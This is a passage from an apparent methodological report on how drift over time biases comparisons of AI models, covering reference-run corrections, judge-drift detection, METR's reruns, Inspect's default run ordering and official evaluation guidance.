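Carry-over also complicates the significance test. Swapping the labels of two slots also changes which arm came before the next slot, so the evaluator no longer knows what every score would have been under the new order. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) solves this by swapping labels only between longer sections that each ran a single arm, and by using only scores that the previous arm could not have affected. The test is valid if the evaluator is right about how long carry-over lasts, but it leaves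 fewer comparisons.

*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises caution with switchbacks if carry-over is large, switching is expensive or the system changes rapidly. If the stricter checks in the example lasted a week, each burn-in period would also take a week, and conditions could easily change in that time. Randomly assigning several separate accounts to each arm would be more practical, if the provider permits it and doesn't link the accounts.

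## Repeated reference runs

Blocking and interleaving require both arms to be available in the same period. If a provider has retired the older model, or a new model appears months after the evaluator tested the others, the evaluator can instead compare each arm with a reference that ran in both periods. A reference run is a repeated run of an unchanged model or item set, used to reveal or correct for drift.

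### The reference correction

Suppose an evaluator tests model A in period 1 and model B in period 2, and runs the same reference model in both. The corrected difference is:

```
(B in period 2 − reference in period 2) − (A in period 1 − reference in period 1)
```

In the refusal example, A scores 70% in period 1 and B scores 72% in period 2, but B scores higher only because every refusal rate rises by 3 points between the periods. If the reference model refuses 60% of the requests in period 1, it refuses 63% in period 2. The corrected difference is (72 − 63) − (70 − 60) = −1 point, which is the true difference.

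If A is still available, it makes the best reference. The formula then reduces to B minus A in period 2, so the old run of A drops out and both arms are tested together. If A is no longer available or is too expensive to rerun, a separate reference is useful.

The choice of reference determines which changes the correction can remove:

| Reference | Changes in the grader | Changes in the harness or test machine | Changes in the provider's service |
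|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers, graded again | yes | no | no |
| Open-weight model on the evaluator's own server | yes | yes | no |
| Another model from the same provider | yes | yes | only those that also affect the arms |

The reference also has to access the model by the same route as the arms. A reference run that used the API directly would have missed all the changes to Claude Code that Anthropic reported in April 2026.

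### A fault that affects only one model

The correction assumes that drift changes the scores of the reference and the arms by the same amount. If the changes differ, the remaining bias is the change in B's score due to the new conditions minus the change in the reference's score.

A repeated reference run can mislead when a fault affects the reference model but not the model being tested. On September 1, 2025, an Anthropic serving fault that put stray characters into answers still affected Sonnet 4 but no longer affected Opus 4.1. As an invented example, suppose an older model scored 70% in July and Opus 4.1 scored 72% on September 1, while Sonnet 4, the reference, fell from 60% to 56% because of the fault.

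```
uncorrected:  72 − 70               = +2
corrected:    (72 − 56) − (70 − 60) = +6
```

Nothing had changed for Opus 4.1, so the uncorrected difference was right and the correction added an error of 4 points. If the fault had affected only Opus 4.1, the reference would have stayed at 60% and the correction would have been zero.

Using several references helps, because if their scores move by clearly different amounts, the assumption must be wrong for at least one of them. But an evaluator can't always choose references that are unaffected by a fault. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models only on September 12, after it had begun investigating the problems in public.

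### How many answers a reference needs

The corrected difference includes sampling noise from four scores instead of two. With 1,000 independent requests per run, the standard error in the refusal example rises from 2.0 to 3.0 points. The reference runs alone contribute about 2.2 points. If the drift is smaller than that, correcting for it typically adds more error than it removes, although the interval around the uncorrected difference would still not account for the drift.

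An evaluator may first want to know whether the reference has moved at all. For a score near 70%, a 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting the change, the required number of independent answers is:

```
answers per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 / (size of change)²
```

Detecting a 2-point change requires about 8,200 answers per period, and detecting a 5-point change requires about 1,300. Detecting a 2-point difference between A and B with the full correction requires twice as many answers as detecting a 2-point change, or about 16,500 in each of the four runs.

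Repeating the same items in both periods reduces these numbers, just as pairing does between arms. In the formula, 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 42% is the chance that two unrelated answers get different verdicts. With repeated items, the evaluator can replace that term with the share of items whose verdict differs between the two runs.

| Items with a different verdict in the second run | Answers per period for a 2-point change | Answers per period for a 5-point change |
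|---|---|---|
| 42% (independent answers) | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 630 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 310 |

In the refusal example, giving all four runs the same 1,000 requests would reduce the standard error of the corrected difference from 3.0 to about 1.5 points. This assumes that 10% of the reference's verdicts change and that these changes are unrelated to the differences between A and B.

One reference series can serve many comparisons, so each comparison doesn't need its own reference runs. But the comparisons then share any errors in the series. If the reference scores 1 point too high by chance in period 2, the correction lowers the score of every model tested in that period by 1 point, and testing more models won't reveal the mistake.

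### Running a reference every day

An evaluator who doesn't know when the next model will appear needs a reference series that is already running. DailyBench, an early attempt, ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, or 25 cents a run. The expense was modest, but a reference series has to keep running through many weeks when nobody needs it.

A more recent series costs ten times as much per day. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) give 16 models just over 100 everyday tasks, such as identifying birds in photographs and decoding words. A full run costs about $50. To save money, they test the most expensive models less often, so the series has the largest gaps for some of the models evaluators most want to compare.

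During the last two weeks of August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, but their daily scores varied enough that they swapped places on some days. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues conclude that performance varies meaningfully over time, but chance could explain swaps like these. If 10% of the verdicts on 105 tasks change between two runs of an unchanged model, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 3 points. A real change would have to be almost 9 points for two runs to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

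The two DeepSeek models had the largest swings, but they took only the 35 text tasks because they can't process images. On the same assumption, their standard error is about 5 points. Running each model twice on the same day would show how much of the variation occurs without drift.

The researchers have better evidence from a trial in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's performance appeared to worsen within days. On July 29, the day after the trial ended, OpenAI reported changes to the model. When a provider doesn't confirm a change, an evaluator could use log-probability tracking to check cheaply whether an endpoint has changed, but this wouldn't show how far its score has moved.

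### Did the system change, or its grader?

If a score falls over time, either the tested system has got worse or the AI judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with a fixed set of reference answers that people have already graded. Changes in the tested system can't affect these stored answers, so if the judge starts to score them differently, the judge must have changed.

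The method uses two monitors. The main one watches the system's scores for a decline, while the other watches the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the reference answers:

1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every reference answer, and the evaluator records the average gap.
2. After every few new answers from the system, the current judge scores one randomly chosen reference answer again.
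3. A program places an imaginary bet that the gap has changed. It wins if the new gap differs from the recorded average in the expected direction, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. If the winnings reach a set multiple of the starting stake, the monitor raises an alarm.

For a bet that the judge has become harsher, the calculation is:

```
new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (recorded average gap − current gap))
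```

The program sets λ, the size of the bet, before the new score comes in. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the stake stays the same on average. The chance that a player in a fair game ever multiplies the stake by 100 is at most 1%, however long the game lasts. Li's first test makes ten bets, one in each direction for each of five grading criteria. With a threshold of 100 for each bet, the chance of ever raising a false alarm about the judge is at most 10%.

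This guarantee holds even if the evaluator checks after every answer. An ordinary significance test loses its error guarantee when repeated that often, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. In Li's experiment, a test at the 5% level, repeated after every reference score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the sequences in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method.

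When the main monitor raises an alarm, the evaluator waits for a set number of further answers. The evaluator then attributes the alarm to the judge if the reference monitor has also raised one, and to the system if it hasn't.

Li tested the method on two real changes to a judge based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. One replaced the model with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria. The other kept the model but used a stricter grading prompt. Each simulated sequence had 1,200 answers, and the judge changed after the first 300. After every five new answers, the judge rescored one of 200 reference answers. The table shows how often the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change.

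| Change to the judge | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, wait of 50 answers | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, wait of 300 answers | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

When a new model became the judge, the method never flagged the system, but this was partly inevitable because the main monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the system's scores too. In half of the sequences with that prompt, the system also got worse, and the method still flagged the judge, as designed. The evaluator would have to recalibrate the judge before finding out that the system had got worse.

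A small reference set can be misleading. With 50 reference answers and one check after every 20 new answers, the method detected the new model in only 4 of 60 sequences of chatbot answers. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by a larger amount, the main monitor responded long before the reference monitor, and the method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 sequences.

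In these experiments, Li simulated a change of judge by switching between sets of scores for stored answers. A live judge may score the same answer differently on two calls, so the average gap from a single pass over 200 answers would be slightly off. The bets would then be slightly unfair, and the 10% limit would no longer hold exactly. Averaging several scores for each reference answer at the start would reduce this problem.

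Detection also takes time. For chatbot answers, the alarm typically came 498 answers, or about 100 reference scores, after the new judge took over. In an evaluation with 1,000 answers per arm, the new judge could have graded about half of one arm's answers by then. Regrading the stored answers would fix the comparison.

### A control arm added late

Reference runs can also help when an evaluator realises too late that a study needed another arm. *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) studied whether models keep following an instruction after the user withdraws it. In each scripted dialogue, a user asked for several extra functions in a program and then cancelled one. A small model, Qwen3-8B, still included the cancelled function in 13.5% of its programs. A one-sentence reminder of the cancellation reduced this to 8.7%.

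Any extra sentence might have had the same effect, so Zhu later added a placebo arm with an irrelevant note of similar length. Its rate was 14.0%. Zhu ran this arm separately from the others and paired its results with theirs by dialogue and repetition, but such pairing does not remove drift, as the earlier example of Monday and Tuesday runs showed.

Zhu therefore measured the drift between the runs directly and reported a range of −2.26 to +2.26 points, though the paper gives few details about the method. The reminder arm's rate was 5.3 points lower than the placebo arm's, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 9.0 points that does not include the uncertainty about drift. If the drift range is also a 95% interval and its error is independent, the combined interval is about 1.0 to 9.6 points, so the reminder still does better than the placebo, but by a less certain margin.

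This check probably cost little, since the API fees for the whole study were $17.87. Chen's comparison of translated documents had a similar gap between runs but did not measure drift. Rerunning the older arm, in which all three documents were translated, would have taken 1,080 conversations and allowed a direct comparison with the later arms.

### METR's reruns of older models

Evaluators rarely retest older models after changing their harness, but METR did so when it revised its time horizons in January 2026. At the same time, it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and revised 53 of the existing ones. The new estimates for the 14 retested models differed from the old ones by between −57% and +55%. The table shows six of these models.

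| Model | Old time horizon | New time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of the new estimates lie within the old uncertainty ranges, but the changes affect the trend. From GPT-4 (1106) to GPT-5, the time horizon grew 16-fold in the old estimates and 59-fold in the new ones. Combining GPT-4's old estimate with GPT-5's new one would give 25-fold growth, which matches neither set. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 to 131 days.

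METR could separate the effect of the harness from that of the tasks because it ran three models in all four combinations:

| Model | Old tasks, old harness | Old tasks, new harness | New tasks, old harness | New tasks, new harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

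The new harness lowered o3's estimate by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough for chance to explain this inconsistency. o3's estimate was higher on the new tasks with either harness, which supports METR's view that the harness accounts for a relatively small share of the revisions.

These reruns also test the reference correction. If GPT-4 (1106) had no longer been available and METR had used o3 as the reference, the correction would have raised GPT-4 (1106)'s estimate from 8.5 to 11 minutes, because o3's estimate rose by 29%. The actual rerun gave 3.6 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 7.5. The other version of GPT-4 would have been a better reference, because its 35% decline implies a corrected estimate of 5.5 minutes. The new tasks caused much of this shift, but a reference that differs greatly from the arm in ability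 could fail in the same way when conditions drift.

Some revisions don't require new runs. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted curves to its results. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026), so the January figures above are no longer current. An evaluator who has kept the results of every attempt can apply such a correction to all models, including retired ones.

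Evaluating a model usually takes METR at least one or two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in total, could finish in about a day, but restarts, repairs and checks for cheating extend the process. An evaluator who waits for notice that a model will be retired may therefore have little time for a last reference run. METR tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, on the new tasks before the models were retired, but it had to use the old harness.

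## What evaluators do and report

A reader can check a comparison for drift only if the evaluator reports when and how each arm ran. The table below compares what three documents say about this. The NAAIMES guide lists what evaluators should do. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of how the choice of provider affects the scores of open-weight models. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* describes Anthropic's test of memory limits. "Not stated" means that the document doesn't mention the item, though the evaluators may still have controlled it or recorded it in their logs.

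| | NAAIMES (what it asks for) | Epoch AI (providers) | *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (memory limits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Record the model version and provider | Names each open-weight model | Same Claude model throughout, version not stated |
| Run dates | Not in the list of things to record; the glossary mentions timestamps | Not stated | Not stated |
| Repeats | Several per item, with the number documented | 4 | 10 on SWE-bench, not stated for Terminal-Bench |
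| Errors | Document them and decide whether to rerun the affected part | Up to 3 retries, then counted as failures | Gives error rates for three settings |
| Machine resources | Not stated | Not stated | Six settings, from strict limits to none |
| Concurrency | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Run order | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reference run | Not stated, but asks for a check against published scores | Not stated, but suggests the developer's own API as a reference | Not stated |

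The three documents show that careful writers on evaluation can leave out the dates and order of their runs. Anthropic's article calls its SWE-bench test a "crossover experiment", a term from medicine for a trial in which each patient receives both treatments in turn. Medical researchers normally report the order of the treatments in such a trial, but the article doesn't give one. Three documents can't establish what evaluators usually do, and none of these is a system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, or a government institute's report on a model it has tested.

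Epoch AI has a stricter rule for the scores it publishes on its Benchmarking Hub than for its provider test. It makes sure no errors remain before it reports a Hub score, except in unusual cases. It also notes that evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with 198 questions.

### How Inspect orders an evaluation

NAAIMES recommends frameworks such as Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) which METR has adopted. Evaluators who use Inspect without choosing a run order get its default, which depends on whether they are comparing models or prompts.

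If an evaluator names several models in one call, Inspect runs them in parallel. UK AISI's documentation page *Parallelism* strongly recommends this to save time, since each provider has its own limit on simultaneous requests. Running models in parallel also gives some protection against drift, because their runs overlap in time.

Comparisons between prompts on a single model lack this protection. Each prompt is a separate task, and Inspect runs one task at a time unless the evaluator raises the limit. UK AISI advises that running tasks in parallel saves time only when each task has very few samples. An evaluator who follows this advice with 1,000 items per prompt will finish the first prompt before starting the second, which is the order most exposed to drift.

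UK AISI's documentation is inconsistent about the default limit. The Python reference, *inspect_ai*, gives it as the number of models, while the command-line reference, *inspect eval*, gives it as 1. An evaluator who wants the arms to overlap should therefore set the limit explicitly and check the start times in the log.

Inspect shuffles the items only if the user asks. UK AISI's *Datasets* presents shuffling mainly as a way to vary the samples during development. Shuffling wouldn't mix the arms, because each arm has its own task. A user who names several models gets overlapping runs by default, but not a random order or strict interleaving.

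Overlapping runs can still have quite different average request times. Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 requests, A in 30 minutes and B in two hours, while refusal rates rise steadily by 1.5 points an hour. The bias is the drift rate times the difference between the runs' average request times.

| Arrangement | Average time of A's answers | Average time of B's answers | Bias in B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
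| A first, then B | 15 minutes | 90 minutes | 1.9 points |
| Both start together | 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.1 points |
| Ten blocks of 100 items, both start together in each | 55.5 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.1 points |

The third arrangement takes no longer than the second and needs no extra requests. In Inspect, the evaluator can set it up with ten successive calls, each running both models on a different range of items. UK AISI's *Task Sources* describes how a user's own code can supply tasks in batches, so that code could also choose at random which arm starts each block.

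Two prompts are even easier to mix, because the evaluator can put both versions of every item into one dataset, label each with its arm, and turn on shuffling. Each sample should have its own identifier so that Inspect can reuse finished samples from the shuffled dataset after an interruption.

### Defaults for load, errors and repeated runs

By default, Inspect adjusts the limit on simultaneous requests separately for each model. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* explains that the limit starts at 20, can rise to 100, and falls by 20% when the provider reports too many requests. Three such cuts would lower the limit for one arm of a comparison from 100 to 51 while the other arm's stayed at 100. This difference matters most on an evaluator's own server, where the number of simultaneous requests determines the batch size. Evaluators can set a fixed limit to give both arms the same maximum. If they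 keep the adjustable limit, they can compare the arms' limits afterwards, because Inspect logs the time of every change.

Inspect also retries failed requests indefinitely. It waits 3 seconds after the first failure and doubles the wait each time, so after ten failures the waits add up to 51 minutes. A retried request can therefore run in a different hour from the rest of its arm. For agents with a time limit, Inspect can count only working time, which excludes the waits between retries but includes time spent waiting for slow model replies.

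By default, Inspect stops the whole run if an error ends a sample. Users can choose to tolerate errors, which leaves the failed samples unscored, and Inspect can also retry those samples. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that retries may give certain kinds of input more chances to succeed, and advises evaluators to check whether retried samples score differently from the others. If a provider's filter blocks an answer, Inspect scores whatever the model or agent produced instead of treating the block as an error, so evaluators who want to separate filtered answers from the model's own refusals must do so themselves.

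Inspect can also combine old and new results without making the time gap between them obvious. UK AISI's *Eval Sets* describes a command that runs many tasks and tracks which ones have finished. If an evaluator repeats the command a month later with one more model, Inspect runs only the new model and keeps the old results for the others. All the logs are then in one folder, even though the new model ran a month after the others. If the evaluator used a new folder, Inspect would run every model again.

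Inspect can also store a model's answers and reuse them when the same request is repeated. Caching is off by default, but once a user turns it on, Inspect keeps answers for seven days unless the user sets a different period. A daily reference run with caching on would mostly return stored answers, so it would show no drift even if the provider had replaced the model.

### What official guidance asks for

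NAAIMES recommends that evaluators record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all relevant settings. It also recommends labelling logs so that others can see how the runs relate. Scoring should always use the same criteria and graders for every arm, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. The guide gives no advice on the order of runs or the time between them.

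The guide also excludes refusal tests and agent evaluations, although it says that many of its practices apply to agents too. Filters, account checks and slow replies are most likely to affect scores in these two kinds of test. The guide treats preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they start. An evaluator could include the dates and run order in that plan with almost no extra work.

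In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST has drafted AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. NAAIMES drew on the draft for its three design principles: comparability, external validity and cost control. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers asked CAISI to consider their findings on the reliability of AI agents.

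NIST's statistical model of item difficulty can also estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Evaluators could add the run date as another source, provided the arms were run on some of the same dates.

Medical researchers have given more direct advice about time. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* suggests using a locked model version and repeating tests to see whether the responses change. It also suggests sending each case as a separate request, so that earlier cases can't influence later ones.

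### When to run

*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* recommends running evals at several times and on several days, which is much easier than following Tschisgale and Wulff's full-week schedule. Their schedule collects ten answers to each question every hour, so a test with 1,000 questions would require 1.68 million answers per arm.

A schedule that dense is useful for detecting daily and weekly cycles. To only average over these cycles, an evaluator can spread an ordinary evaluation across the week. Sending about six of the 1,000 questions to both arms each hour would cover all 168 hours with 1,000 answers per arm. The evaluator should assign questions to hours at random so that the hardest ones don't all fall on the same day.

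Evaluators of agents can do something similar if they already plan to repeat each task. METR, for example, could spread its six attempts at each task over six days, which would fit within its usual one or two weeks. The evaluation would take longer if METR had to wait for the last attempt to finish before starting its checks.

The time since a model's release also matters. Epoch AI found that providers were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, a newer model, than established ones such as Qwen3. It says other models have also launched with bugs that providers later fixed. Benchmarking organisations want to publish scores quickly, so they often test a new model when its service is least reliable. A model tested in its launch week can therefore look worse than it is when compared with an older one, even if both are run on the same day. Repeating the comparison a few weeks later would show whether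 the gap has changed.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends moving tasks that an agent has mastered into a suite that runs continuously to catch drift. Scores near 100% vary little by chance, so small drops are easier to detect. If answers are independent, detecting a fall from 98% to 96% takes about 1,100 answers per period, while detecting a 2-point change near 70% takes about 8,200. But easy tasks may be the last to fail when conditions get slightly worse, so a steady score on them doesn't show that harder tasks are unaffected.

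### The case for lighter practice

Drift is often not an evaluator's largest problem. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores from single runs of coding agents had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero. The difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of more than 2.1 points even without drift. An evaluator with limited time and money may therefore learn more from additional attempts than from rerunning an old model.

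Other choices can change scores by much more than a few points. Epoch AI reports that switching the software that operates the agent changed SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on another benchmark between two ways of calling its model. Prompt wording mattered less in Epoch AI's own test of an open-weight OpenAI model, where average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures. The test had only 198 questions, so chance could explain the differences.

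A benchmark may also contain faulty tasks, which changing the schedule of runs cannot fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated pipeline with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, while others accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

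Small tests are often enough early in a product's development, when each change has a large effect. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks. If a change raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 70% on 50 tasks, the 30-point gain is about three standard errors, even in an unpaired comparison, and a 3-point drift would hardly affect the decision.

Developers who reserve servers for their evaluations face less drift, although their own changes to the harness, tasks and graders remain a risk. Outside evaluators may have only days to test a model before its release, which limits how often they can repeat a run.

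These are good reasons not to rerun every old model, but they don't justify running one arm after the other. If both arms use the same agent software and the same faulty tasks, much of the resulting error cancels out of the difference, but drift between the runs doesn't. Drift can therefore distort the comparison more than those errors do, even when it is much smaller. If both arms have to run anyway, blocking them adds no extra requests.

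Rerunning an old model alongside a new one costs money because it doubles the number of requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on the size of the lead. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* suggests being sceptical of leads below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. Its reasoning concerns machine resources, but the threshold is also sensible for drift, since effects of 1 to 3 points are plausible. A 20-point lead would probably hold even if the runs were a month apart, but a 2-point lead might not, so in that case the evaluator should either rerun the old model or report that the order is uncertain.

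### Rare harmful answers

The lighter practice is riskiest when the outcome is rare, as with harmful answers from a well-protected model. Suppose a service gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests without its filter and to 0.1% with it. An evaluator sends 10,000 requests to each of two arms that are in fact identical. The filter works throughout A's run but fails for 22% of B's:

```
A: 0.1% of 10,000                    = 10 harmful answers
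B: (78% × 0.1% + 22% × 1%) of 10,000 = about 30 harmful answers
```

B appears to be three times as dangerous as A, and the difference is about 3.2 standard errors. The filter's failure changed only 0.2% of B's answers, so the evaluator would be unlikely to notice it in the overall refusal rate. An evaluator with a 0.2% limit on harmful answers would approve A and reject B. If both arms had run in every block, the failure would have affected them about equally, and harmful answers would have clustered in the same blocks for both.

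An evaluator who tests on only one day can also miss a danger entirely. Suppose a faulty setting makes a service unsafe on one day in ten, at random, and testing on such a day always reveals it. A one-day test has a 90% chance of missing the problem, however many requests the evaluator sends. Spreading the same requests over seven days reduces this chance to 48%, and it takes 29 days to bring it below 5%. Most evaluators can't wait that long before a release, so they would have to keep testing for such rare faults after the model is in use.
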